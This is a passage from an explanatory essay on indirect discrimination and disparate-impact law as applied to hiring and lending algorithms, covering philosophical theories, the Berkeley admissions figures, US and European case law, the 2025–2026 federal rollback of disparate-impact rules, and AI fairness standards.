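A rule can subordinate a group, meaning that it helps keep the group's social standing below that of others. Rules often do this by suiting the dominant group and ignoring everyone else's needs. A rule can also deny people deliberative freedom, which is the freedom to decide things like where to work without always having to treat a trait such as their sex as a disadvantage. Or it can deny them a basic good, something they need to be, and be seen as, full participants in society. Moreau's example is clean water, which the Canadian government has failed to supply to many indigenous communities.

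Fitness tests like Meiorin's were originally based on men's aerobic capacity, which makes the male body the norm for firefighters. A woman thinking of applying has to consider whether her sex will count against her. The third kind of wrong is less clear here, because people can participate fully in society without this job.

This account explains why women have a complaint that slow men lack. Slow runners don't have a lower standing across many areas of life, and a slow man doesn't have to worry that his sex will count against him. Critics object that the three wrongs may be one, since having to keep a trait constantly in mind seems to matter most when society already looks down on people who have it. If they are right, Moreau's theory is simpler than it appears, but it still supports the decision in Meiorin.

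Moreau also separates whether a practice wrongs someone from whether it is justified. A small bookshop in a historic building may be unable to afford a lift. Moreau suggests that the owner wrongs people in wheelchairs but is not obliged, all things considered, to install one. The government may then have a duty to help pay for it.

If a running test really was necessary, this approach could imply that the government wrongs the women it excludes but is justified in doing so. It seems odd to say that an employer wrongs someone by not sending her into a fire she might be unable to escape. But the bookshop example does show that when one party has a good excuse, others may still be responsible. Even if the fire service had to keep the test, someone might owe women a fair chance to train for it.

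Moreau's argument also applies to the lender's complaint that it shouldn't have to pay for what employers did. Somebody always bears the burden of a discriminatory practice, and if the organisation doesn't, the people it excludes do, though they are equally innocent. Many changes are also cheap, such as letting cashiers sit so that people with muscular disabilities can do the job. This is a reason to reject the claim that an innocent lender should never have to pay, but it doesn't show that the lender should pay the whole cost, because taxpayers could share it.

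### Neglecting people's interests

Moreau thinks most people who discriminate indirectly are also negligent. She describes three kinds of employer who use a test that screens out minorities. One knows of a better test but doesn't bother to adopt it. Another suspects a better test exists but avoids finding out. A third has never considered that minority employees might deserve promotion. All three give these employees' interests less weight than avoiding a little trouble for themselves.

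This account applies fairly easily to software. In *Fairness in Machine Learning: Lessons from Political Philosophy*, Binns (2018) points out that if discrimination requires contempt or hostility, an algorithm can't discriminate, because it has no such attitudes. But its builders can still negligently ignore or overlook a disparity. A lender that never compares its approval rates across groups could be at fault in this way.

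Philosophers such as John Gardner and Richard Arneson deny that an employer has any prior duty to give these interests weight. If they are right, neglecting these interests can't be wrong on that ground, though the law may still have good reasons to prohibit the practice. One reply is that anyone who offers jobs or services to the public benefits from social cooperation and so should accept some of its burdens.

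Another problem arises when an employer looks hard for a better test and reasonably but mistakenly concludes that none exists. Women then lose jobs for no good reason, though nobody has been careless. Moreau thinks such cases are rare, and that it can still be right to make the employer pay for the change. They may be more common in machine learning, because a developer can't try every possible model. Neglect therefore seems to explain when someone deserves blame better than it explains what is wrong with the disparity.

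### Whether it is discrimination at all

Eidelson argues that discrimination occurs only when the way someone regards a person's trait helps explain why they treat that person worse. This covers some rules that look neutral. *Direct and Indirect Discrimination* (Cossette-Lefebvre, 2020) discusses his example, taken from the novelist Anatole France, of a law that forbids rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges. Legislators who passed such a law probably gave poor people's interests less weight because they were poor, so Eidelson counts it as ordinary direct discrimination, committed when the law was made.

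The running test would be discriminatory in the same way if the officials who designed it had been less concerned about excluding women than about excluding men. Otherwise, Eidelson would say that the result may be an unjust distribution of jobs but isn't discrimination.

He has two main reasons for using the word "discrimination" narrowly. If any action or omission that leaves a disadvantaged group worse off counted as discrimination, a state would discriminate whenever it failed to increase funding for middle schools. The broader usage also treats hostility towards a group as one case among many, although most people see it as the central one.

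Cossette-Lefebvre replies with the example of the seniority rule from the 1969 case described earlier. Everyone at the company might once have accepted the rule as fair, but after segregation ended, it kept Black workers in the worse jobs. Cossette-Lefebvre thinks that calling this an unequal distribution leaves out how the rule reproduced segregation.

Eidelson can agree that the result was unjust and that the law should prevent it, so the dispute is partly about a word. But the dispute can affect who should act. If the problem is distribution, the main aim is for women to get a fair share of good jobs, and the government might achieve this without changing one employer's test. If the test itself wrongs Meiorin, better jobs for other women would not resolve her complaint.

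Hellman's principle against compounding injustice explains what was wrong with the seniority rule, but it is less useful for judging the running test, because women's lower aerobic capacity did not result from injustice.

### Opportunity and choice

Views about opportunity and responsibility can also make a disparity acceptable. Binns notes that most people would object to a test for voters but not to a test for job applicants. Both tests give everyone the same chance to pass, but voting rights shouldn't depend on talent or effort, whereas hiring the best qualified person can be fair.

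"Equality of opportunity" has a narrower meaning in machine learning than in philosophy. Hardt and colleagues use it for a condition under which people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. This condition takes as given who would repay. Philosophers also ask how people came to be good or bad candidates, for example whether they could afford training.

Luck egalitarians hold that inequalities are fair if they result from people's free choices and informed gambles, but not if they result from luck. Binns uses this view to criticise COMPAS for considering whether defendants had family, friends or neighbours with higher rates of crime. Even if these facts weren't correlated with race, it could be unfair to hold them against someone who didn't choose them.

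Choice doesn't always make a disadvantage fair either. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson objects that luck egalitarianism would not compensate people who choose to care for dependents instead of working full time. Similarly, Binns suggests that someone who stays in a high-crime neighbourhood to improve it may deserve protection from the consequences.

People partly choose how fit they are, because they can train, but they don't choose the body they train with. A luck egalitarian would regret any income a woman loses because of her physiology. A fire service still needn't hire people who can't do the work, because society could make up the loss in other ways. Unchosen differences can therefore justify a hiring decision without justifying all of its effects on people's lives.

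### The Berkeley admissions figures

In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the 8,442 men and 35% of the 4,321 women who applied for graduate study, according to DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*. *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (2016) concludes that nobody sued the university over the gap, although people often say someone did.

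The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* gives the figures for the six largest departments, which received over a third of the applications.

| Department | Men who applied | Women who applied | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 108 | 62% | 82% |
| B | 560 | 25 | 63% | 68% |
| C | 325 | 593 | 37% | 34% |
| D | 417 | 375 | 33% | 35% |
| E | 191 | 393 | 28% | 24% |
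| F | 373 | 341 | 6% | 7% |
| **Total** | **2,691** | **1,835** | **45%** | **30%** |

Women had a higher admission rate than men in four of the six departments, but a much lower rate overall. This is because 51% of the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Weighting each department by its total number of applicants gives an average admission rate of 39% for men and 43% for women.

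In the original 1975 analysis, Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell found a similar pattern across the university. Few departments admitted significantly more or fewer women than expected, and after allowing for differences between departments there was a small bias in favour of women.

This largely clears the admissions committees, since a committee can't choose who applies to its department. But the table doesn't include applicants' qualifications, so it can't clear them completely. If the 108 women who applied to department A were much better qualified than the men, even their 82% admission rate might have been too low.

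The university as a whole has a weaker defence. Departments A and C received almost the same number of applications, but A admitted about 600 people and C only about 320. Women made up 12% of A's applicants and 65% of C's. Admission rates depend on the number of places as well as on applicants' choices, and a university has some control over how many places each department offers. Like the running test, the allocation of places was a neutral policy that disadvantaged women, so Berkeley would need to justify it. It may have had good reasons, such as the cost of teaching or students' job prospects.

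It also matters why women chose the departments they did. A woman who knew the odds and preferred a competitive field has less to complain about than one whose school discouraged her from studying mathematics. Bickel and colleagues thought that upbringing and education had steered women towards crowded fields with less funding and often poorer job prospects. If so, much of the responsibility for the gap shifts from the committees to schools and families, but women's choice of department doesn't make the gap fair.

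### Choosing what may explain a gap

Comparing men and women within each department treats the choice of department as an acceptable reason for a difference. Any other adjustment involves a similar judgement. A company that compares the pay of men and women with the same job title, for example, leaves out any unfairness in who gets promoted.

Suppose a lender approves 80% of applicants from the north of a city and 40% from the south, even though people from both areas are equally likely to repay. Three-quarters of group A and one-quarter of group B live in the north, so the lender approves 70% of A and 50% of B. The gap disappears if we compare people from the same area, but only because we are then taking for granted the lender's preference for the north, which has nothing to do with repayment.

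Jongbin Jung and colleagues call this problem included-variable bias. They propose estimating each person's risk from all the available information, then comparing decisions for people with the same estimated risk. In the example, everyone has the same risk, so the 20-percentage-point gap remains, and the lender has to explain why it prefers the north. If people in the south were less likely to repay, some or all of the gap would count as explained under this method.

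This is a good way to find out whether a lender is following its own stated aim. It is harder to use where the aim is unclear, as in graduate admissions, where people disagree about what makes a good student. It also depends on accurate risk estimates. If the strict debt collector's entries made group B look riskier than it was, comparing people with equal estimated risk would hide part of the problem. Jung and colleagues therefore calculate how much errors in the estimates could change the result.

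Even perfect risk estimates would leave a moral question open. A member of group B may be a higher risk because employers underpaid her, and comparing her only with equally risky people assumes that it is fair for the lender to hold that risk against her.

### Fair and unfair causal routes

Under another test, described by Binns, a system treats a person fairly if it would have made the same decision had they belonged to a different group. A woman applying to Berkeley might have chosen a different department had she been born a man, so the university could fail this test even if every committee ignored applicants' sex.

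Some researchers therefore draw a diagram of the causes and mark each route through it as fair or unfair. Sex could affect admission at Berkeley through the choice of department, or through how a committee treats men and women who apply to the same department. Researchers can estimate the effect of each route by combining one sex's choices of department with the other's admission rates, if they assume the applicants were otherwise alike.

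| Choice of department | Admission rates within departments | Overall admission rate |
|---|---|---|
| Men's | Men's | 45% |
| Women's | Men's | 30% |
| Women's | Women's | 30% |
| Men's | Women's | 51% |

The whole gap comes from the choice of department, which is all that changes between the first row and the second. Only the committees' treatment of the two sexes changes between the second row and the third, and that has no effect. So either the entire gap was unfair to women or none of it was, depending on whether one considers the effect of department choice fair.

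The last row shows that women would have done better than men if they had applied to the same departments as men and kept their own admission rates. On this comparison, the committees seem to favour women, and the choice of department seems to matter even more. The size of each effect therefore depends on which comparison one makes.

The diagram makes these judgements visible, but it can't show which routes are fair. A single route can also combine different reasons. Some women may have chosen a department because they loved the subject, and others because a teacher had put them off a different one, but the university's records show only which department they chose.

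### Whether one can change sex and keep everything else the same

Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann object to separating a person's sex from facts such as what she studied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates their argument with an algorithm that selects computer programmers. The algorithm has no data on applicants' sex, but it learns that people who studied mathematics do well. Society steers men into mathematics and women away from it. If part of being a man is being expected to study mathematics, then the algorithm is already using sex when it selects people who studied mathematics.

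On this view, comparing men and women in the same Berkeley department doesn't isolate the effect of sex, because it controls for part of what being a woman meant in 1973 and measures only the effect of the rest. The earlier objection to matching Black and white borrowers by income is the same.

Hu also argues from the case of a manager who fires a woman because she rejected his sexual advances. One test for sex discrimination is to ask whether he would have fired her if she had been a man. If we assume he would have been attracted to her as a man too, he would still have fired her, so by this test he did not discriminate. If we assume he would still have been attracted only to women, he would not have made the advances or fired her, so by this test he did discriminate. To choose between these assumptions, we first have to decide whether punishing someone for rejecting an advance treats her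 worse because of her sex, which is what the test was meant to determine.

One can accept this argument without accepting that studying mathematics is part of being a man. The argument shows that a causal test depends on an earlier judgement about what to hold fixed. On a more modest version of Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection, researchers must likewise say what they count as part of race or sex and defend that choice.

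The philosopher Naftali Weinberger replies that causal tests can still work if they focus on the signals of race or sex that a decision-maker receives. For example, an experimenter could send a committee the same application under a man's name and a woman's name without having to settle what sex is.

This is a convincing defence of using causal tests to find out how a committee responds to applicants' sex. But it doesn't settle whether the choice of department excuses the gap at Berkeley, because changing the name on an application leaves the department the same.

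## How anti-discrimination law separates justified from unjustified disparities

Courts have to decide cases about unintended disparities even though philosophers disagree about what makes such disparities wrong. American employment law divides the decision into steps and specifies which side must prove what at each step.

### *Griggs* and the three steps

Until the mid-1960s Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, restricted Black workers at one of its plants to the lowest-paid department. When it opened the other departments to them, it required a high school diploma or a passing score on standardised tests. According to the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. White employees hired before the requirement did satisfactory work without a diploma.

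Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans job discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against the company even though lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. It held that Title VII also forbids requirements that exclude a group and have no significant relation to job performance.

Congress wrote this approach into the statute in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's legal advisers, sets out the steps:

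1. The worker must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must then prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity."
3. If the employer proves this, the worker can still win by showing that another practice would meet the employer's needs with a smaller disparity, and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

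Lawyers call this burden shifting, and it matters most when the evidence is poor. If nobody knows whether a test predicts good work, the employer loses under the 1991 Act because it has to prove the connection. The employer would have won under *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), in which the Supreme Court left the burden of persuasion with the worker. Congress overrode that part of the decision in the 1991 Act.

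Another part of the *Wards Cove* ruling is still law. The company in the case ran a salmon cannery in Alaska, where most cannery workers were not white and most other workers were. The Court held that workers could not rely only on comparing the two workforces and must identify the practice responsible for the disparity. Identifying that practice could be impossible when a model combines hundreds of features. But the statute lets a court treat a decision process as a single practice if its parts can't be separated for analysis, which presumably covers many models.

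### What the four-fifths rule measures

The four-fifths rule is the best-known standard for how large a disparity must be before an employer has to explain it. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies issued in 1978. Under the rule, the agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of disparate impact if it is below 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate.

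The guidelines cover employment, but lenders can calculate the same ratio. In the first lending example it is 0.786, so the lender narrowly fails. It would pass if it approved eight more people in group B, since 448 is 80% of 560. It would also pass, without helping anyone, if it refused ten more people in group A, since 440 is 80% of 550.

Whether the lender has wronged anyone is unlikely to depend on eight loans. A panel advising California's fair employment agency devised the rule in the early 1970s, reportedly as a compromise between members who wanted 70% and members who wanted 90%.

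The ratio can also be a poor guide to how much a gap matters. If a lender approves 98% of one group and 92% of another, the ratio is 0.94, well above the four-fifths threshold, even though members of the second group are four times as likely to be refused. If it approves 2% and 1.5%, the ratio is 0.75, below the threshold, even though the difference amounts to one applicant in 200. Small samples are also a problem. If each group has only 25 applicants, approving 14 and 11 gives the same ratio of 0.786 as before. But if the lender decided each application by a coin flip, a gap at least that large, in one direction or the other, would appear about half the time. Under the guidelines, agencies should also consider statistical and practical significance, which addresses some of these problems.

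The rule makes more sense as a way to decide which practices to examine more closely. A threshold of 95% would force many blameless employers to defend themselves, while one of 50% would leave many needless barriers unexamined. As with inductive risk, the right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. This is a moral reason to have some threshold, but not a reason to set it at 80% in particular.

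Failing the test therefore doesn't establish a wrong, since even a flawless predictor of repayment would have a ratio of 0.667. Passing isn't a complete defence either, as the Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). A state agency required candidates for promotion to pass a written exam first, and Black candidates passed at 68% of the white rate. The agency then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones. The Court still allowed Black employees who had failed the exam to challenge it, because Title VII protects individuals, and promoting other Black candidates did nothing for those who had failed.

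### Whether predicting something is enough

A firm will usually defend its use of a model at the second step by showing that the model's predictions are accurate. Barocas and Selbst concluded in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) that this defense will often work. If the target variable is related to the job and the model predicts it reasonably well, the law seems to accept the disparity.

Whether a disparity is justified then depends largely on the target variable. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), a paper mill defended its tests by comparing scores with supervisors' rankings of employees. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the mill had asked supervisors only which of two workers did the better job, so nobody could tell what criteria they had used. A model trained on managers' ratings can have the same weakness. Its accuracy doesn't justify a disparity, because it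 measures only how well the model's predictions match those ratings.

Evolv's finding about commuting is a harder case. Distance from work predicted how soon people would quit, and replacing staff is expensive, but living nearby doesn't make anyone better at the work. Whether using distance to choose whom to hire is "job related" depends on whether staying in a job counts as part of doing it well.

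A connection can also be real but too weak to be useful. With a million records, a correlation of 0.01 is far stronger than chance would produce, but it explains only 0.01% of the variation in the outcome. An employer could truthfully call such a feature predictive, but it would be odd to call it a necessity. Under the Uniform Guidelines, employers should have evidence that a procedure is useful as well as valid.

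The Office of Legal Counsel argues for a much lower standard. In its view, a practice need only be rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and courts should presume that aptitude tests, background checks and high school graduation requirements are job-related. Its complaint about the guidelines is fair, because they list 34 "essential" items of documentation for a study that checks a test against job performance, and many small employers couldn't produce such a study.

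But the presumption would have covered Duke Power's diploma requirement. The Office answers that there was a serious risk of intentional discrimination there, because the company had segregated its jobs and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. The Supreme Court didn't rely on that history in *Griggs*, though the Office's reading of it is reasonable. Congress also said in the 1991 Act that it was adopting the concept of business necessity from *Griggs* and other decisions before *Wards Cove*. The Office relies instead on *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 housing case in which the Court said defendants must have leeway to explain the valid interests behind their policies.

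The two standards could give different results for a tool like the one that ranked patients by predicted cost. Controlling costs is a valid purpose, and the tool predicted costs well, so a developer could easily meet the weaker standard. Under the stricter one, the developer would have to show why a programme for patients with complex illnesses needed to select people by predicted cost.

### Proportionality in Europe and Britain

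European and British courts weigh the harm of a disparity more openly. Under European Union law and Britain's Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is lawful only if it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Roughly, a court considers whether the aim is legitimate, whether the rule helps achieve it, whether a less harmful rule would work as well, and whether the harm is excessive compared with the benefit.

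A Bulgarian case from 2015 shows why the last step matters. To prevent tampering, the electricity company CHEZ placed meters in a mostly Roma district six or seven metres above the ground, too high for residents to read. Elsewhere it placed them at 1.7 metres. The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that preventing fraud was a legitimate aim, but said that the practice could be disproportionate even if nothing else would prevent tampering as effectively. It left the final decision to the Bulgarian court.

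American law has no separate step of this kind. If an employer proves business necessity and nobody finds a suitable alternative, the practice is lawful, however many people it excludes. A judge could still do some weighing when deciding what counts as a necessity.

British law also lets people challenge a practice that disadvantages their group without proving why it does. The UK Supreme Court held this in *Essop v Home Office* (2017), where minority civil servants had passed a promotion test at about 40% of the rate of white candidates and nobody knew why. Applicants assessed by an opaque model are in much the same position. Once they show the disadvantage, the employer has to justify the practice, including by showing that it couldn't reasonably have used a less harmful one.

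British courts do not accept saving money alone as a legitimate aim. A lender would have to show another aim, such as avoiding loans that people can't repay.

Proportionality makes the moral judgement explicit but gives little guidance on how to make it. Two judges could agree on how much fraud the high meters prevented and how humiliating they were, yet disagree about whether the harm was excessive. This makes it hard for a firm to know in advance which model it may use.

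### How much a firm must give up for a smaller gap

Suppose a default costs the lender twice what a repaid loan earns. In the first lending example, with 800 repaid loans and 200 defaults, the lender's net profit would be 400 times the profit on one repaid loan. Suppose the lender also finds three other models for the same 2,000 applicants.

| Model | Approved in A | Approved in B | Ratio | Defaults | Profit |
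|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 560 | 440 | 0.79 | 200 | 400 |
| Same profit | 545 | 470 | 0.86 | 205 | 400 |
| 2% less profit | 545 | 489 | 0.90 | 214 | 392 |
| 25% less profit | 540 | 540 | 1.00 | 260 | 300 |

If the third step of the American test applies, the lender should probably switch to the model that earns the same profit. It would have a good argument against switching to the one that would cost it a quarter of its profit and leave 60 more people in default. It is harder to say whether it should switch to the model that would cost it 2%.

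The Office of Legal Counsel thinks an alternative must be equally effective, taking cost into account, so it would let the lender refuse. Title VII doesn't contain the words "equally effective". Congress referred courts to the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before the Supreme Court used that phrase in *Wards Cove*. But four justices had taken a similar view in 1988, so the history doesn't settle whether the requirement applies.

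A loss of 2% may be due to chance. If the lender tested its current model on another 2,000 applicants of the same kind, its profit would typically differ from 400 by about 39. A difference of 8 between two models could easily disappear in a new test, though testing both on the same people would give a more precise comparison. The Office says that the employer should win if an alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, and with models it often will be. That uncertainty would favour the applicants instead if the lender had to prove the loss.

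*Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Talia Gillis, Vitaly Meursault and Berk Ustun, 2024) presents a method that sets a minimum level of performance and searches for the linear model with the smallest disparity. The method either finds a less discriminatory model or certifies that none exists. A certificate would help a lender facing a lawsuit, but it covers only linear models and the data used in the search.

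Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas have examined the limits of such searches. One limit comes from base rates. In the lending example, if the lender approves half of each group, it must refuse at least 100 repayers in A, where 600 people would repay, and approve at least 100 non-repayers in B, where only 400 would. At least 10% of its decisions will be wrong. But its current model is wrong about 20% of applicants, so base rates don't rule out a model that is equally accurate and has no gap. The lender's data may not be good enough to build one, however.

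They also found that searching for the best alternative can be computationally very hard, though simple methods often find a good one. In practice, a model can also look better on past applicants by luck. If the lender tries 200 versions and picks the one with the smallest gap, some of its advantage will probably vanish with new applicants. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas conclude that a purely numerical definition of a less discriminatory algorithm won't work, and that courts need some standard of reasonableness. They also warn that an alternative that meets the firm's needs can leave consumers worse off, including members of the disadvantaged group.

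American law requires the claimant to identify a less discriminatory alternative, but the firm usually has the data and engineers needed to find one, so the rule favours firms that never look. Requiring firms to make a reasonable search would address that, and would fit Moreau's view that neglecting a better option can be a wrong in itself.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

A lawsuit over hiring software shows how hard even the first step can be. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications through its platform. In *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, Sellers (2026) reported in June that a federal judge had refused to dismiss claims against the company.

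On May 16, 2025, the court provisionally allowed people with age discrimination claims to join the case as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. The plaintiffs also want to represent nationwide classes with claims about race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday asked the court on November 10 to reject those classes and break up the age-discrimination group. The judge will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

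The case concerns three features. One compares a résumé with a job posting, another measures how well an application matches a vacancy, and a third brings past applicants to recruiters' attention. Workday says that two companies built them and each customer decides whether to switch them on. It also says that employers make the decisions, and there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined the age group.

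If Workday is right, the plaintiffs can't treat its software as a single practice with a single effect. Workday also says that the records the plaintiffs obtained don't include age, so their expert didn't analyse it. Without such data, an applicant could be unable to measure a disparity that exists.

Workday argues that applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that hadn't. This argument is weaker than it sounds. People generally join a lawsuit like this because employers turned them down, so they would report rejections from both kinds of employer even if the software made rejection much more likely. A useful comparison would need data on everyone who applied, including the people who got jobs.

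No court has yet decided whether the software caused a disparity, so nobody has reached the questions of business necessity and alternatives.

### Whether the law pushes employers to decide by race

Critics of disparate-impact liability believe it undermines equal treatment. They argue that employers should ignore race, and that liability for unequal results forces them to monitor it instead. According to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation* (2026), President Trump and other critics also say that the threat of lawsuits stops businesses from choosing people on merit, and that the theory wrongly treats a difference in outcomes as proof of discrimination.

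*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) arose from written and oral exams that New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters seeking promotion. On the lieutenant's exam, 58% of white candidates passed, compared with 32% of Black candidates and 20% of Hispanic candidates. Fearing a disparate-impact lawsuit, the city threw out the results, and firefighters who had done well sued. The Supreme Court ruled for them. It held that an employer can't take a race-based action like this one without a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact, and that a statistical gap alone is not enough.

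The Office of Legal Counsel argues that the law systematically creates the kind of pressure New Haven faced. Almost every job requirement disadvantages some protected group, so employers can't avoid disparities by choosing their requirements carefully. If defending a requirement is also slow and expensive, the safest course is to balance the number of people selected from each group. On this view, the government is making employers discriminate, which the Constitution forbids the government itself to do.

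In September 2026 the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states gave the opposite account in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They say the law targets only unjustified barriers, that removing those barriers benefits everyone, and that looking at effects can also expose hidden prejudice.

The facts of *Griggs* support them. Two-thirds of white men in North Carolina had no high school diploma either, so ending the requirement opened jobs to them too. Duke Power could do this without considering anyone's race. The reply is less convincing when the number of promotions is fixed, because a new exam will then help some candidates at the expense of others. The people who would have been promoted under the old exam have little to complain about if it was arbitrary. They do have grounds for complaint if it was a good test of who could lead a fire crew, but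 in that case the law doesn't require the employer to abandon it.

The employer may not know in advance which kind of exam it has, so the critics have a point. The four-fifths rule makes the problem worse by giving companies a numerical target. A lender that is eight group B approvals short of the 80% threshold might find it cheaper to approve eight more people in that group than to examine its model.

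The law limits this temptation. The 1991 Act bans employers from adjusting test scores or cutoffs by race. After *Teal*, people excluded by an unnecessary test can sue an employer even if its totals are balanced. An employer could still quietly favour one group, but that would be illegal and might not prevent a lawsuit.

The Office of Legal Counsel proposes to keep disparate-impact claims only to detect practices that are probably intentionally discriminatory, an approach it takes from *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 voting rights decision. The proposal resembles Eidelson's narrow concept of discrimination, and it would remove much of the pressure to balance numbers across groups. It would also exclude many harms from software. A model trained on a strict debt collector's records can produce a disparity that nobody intended, so the disparity would rarely suggest a hidden motive.

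The Office says that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Yet it accepts that an employer can be liable for refusing an equally effective practice with a smaller disparity. An employer that compares two equally good models and picks the one with the smaller racial gap therefore seems to be following the statute in a way the Office would treat as intentional discrimination.

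*Ricci* offers a better distinction, based on timing. The Court said that before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. New Haven acted only after people had studied for the exam and knew that they might have earned a promotion. By analogy, a company should be freer to compare models before it uses one than to change applicants' results afterwards. The Court didn't decide whether the Constitution permits all of this, and Justice Scalia predicted that it would eventually have to.

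### The federal withdrawal of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, Trump's Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to stop relying on disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The effect of each agency's withdrawal depends on the legal source of the rule it had been applying.

Several federal departments have moved to end disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money, such as schools and hospitals. The rules came from departmental regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which Congress never amended to cover disparate impact. The Justice Department published its withdrawal on December 10, 2025, and the Transportation Department announced its own on June 10, 2026. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the Education Department followed on July 23 with a rule that took effect at once, without public comment.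 The Health Department has also issued a final rule, which KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) analysed on October 9.

These withdrawals matter because the Supreme Court held in 2001 that private citizens can't sue to enforce such Title VI regulations. In many American schools, Black students have been more likely than others to be suspended or expelled. Parents who think a neutral discipline policy is needlessly causing this disparity can no longer ask the Education Department to apply its old rule. The department says the rule made schools engage in racial balancing.

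The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rule on credit is in force despite the October lawsuit and an earlier one that fair housing groups filed in May. The Federal Trade Commission, which proposed in July to treat some efforts to reduce disparities as deception, has since stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026).

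Employment is different because the three steps are in the statute. The Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion on June 9 at the request of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII. But the opinion doesn't have the force of law, and employers can still be liable (Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The opinion doesn't address age discrimination, which a separate statute covers, so its constitutional argument doesn't apply to the 15,000 people with age claims in *Mobley*. Workday could still try to use it against the claims about race.

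The EEOC has been withdrawing its guidance. On July 6, it rescinded its 1979 affirmative action guidelines. On October 8, Colvin (2026) reported in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* that the agency had voted to drop its 2012 advice on applicants with criminal histories.

The EEOC also planned to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, the interpretive guidelines that include the four-fifths rule. The rescission was planned for November and would take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review, but no final rule appears to have followed by early December. OPM, the federal personnel office, has already removed the guidelines from its hiring regulations, though it still requires federal hiring practices to be job-related.

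A worker can therefore still bring a disparate-impact claim under Title VII, even if the EEOC won't help. The attorneys general say that neither the president nor an agency can rewrite a law passed by Congress, and that they will keep enforcing their own states' laws.

Losing the guidelines could also hurt employers. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains that the guidelines gave employers an accepted method for proving business necessity. Without them, employers will still have to prove business necessity but will know less about what evidence a court will accept. Courts might continue to apply the same principles, so the article advises employers to keep their validation records.

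## Whether procedural frameworks can settle the question

A lender that approves 79 people in group B for every 100 in group A may want to know whether the gap is acceptable before anyone sues. It could consult AI standards and laws. Most of these are procedural frameworks, which prescribe steps such as testing, documentation and review rather than a result. The lender would need them to define when a model is biased and how large a gap is allowed.

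### The voluntary standards

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary. Its main instruction on this subject is that fairness and bias "are evaluated and results are documented." NIST does not define fairness, because "perceptions of fairness differ among cultures and may shift depending on application." The framework also "does not prescribe risk tolerance", so each organisation has to decide how much risk it will accept.

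*Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an earlier NIST report by Reva Schwartz and colleagues, describes bias in more than one sense. It cites a definition of bias as "the degree to which a reference value deviates from the truth." By that definition, the lender's files are unbiased if every label is correct. The report also describes systemic bias, which arises when institutions work in ways that favour some social groups over others, even without conscious prejudice. If employers underpaid group B, the same files could be biased in this second sense. Schwartz and colleagues add that "it is not possible to achieve zero risk of bias", which makes it more important to know how much bias is acceptable.

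ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems, and outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets it. The organisation must adopt criteria for "distinguishing acceptable from non-acceptable risks" and assess what its systems could do to individuals, groups and society. A lender that accepts a gap of up to 5 percentage points in approvals and one that accepts a gap of up to 25 could both be certified.

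IEEE 7003-2024, a standard from the engineers' association IEEE, deals specifically with algorithmic bias. It includes "criteria for selecting validation data sets for bias quality control", and its users keep a record, called a bias profile, of the decisions they make about bias over a system's life. A lender could use this record to explain its choices later, but not to decide which choices to make.

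Some documents do list measures of fairness. ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021) covers demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates, and predictive equality, which requires equal false positive rates. In the first lending example, the lender fails demographic parity, with selection rates of 56% and 44%, but satisfies predictive equality, with a false positive rate of 20% in both groups. It would still have to decide which measure matters.

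The standards leave so much open with good reason, since they are meant to serve lenders, hospitals and makers of image generators, and no single limit would make sense for all of them.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

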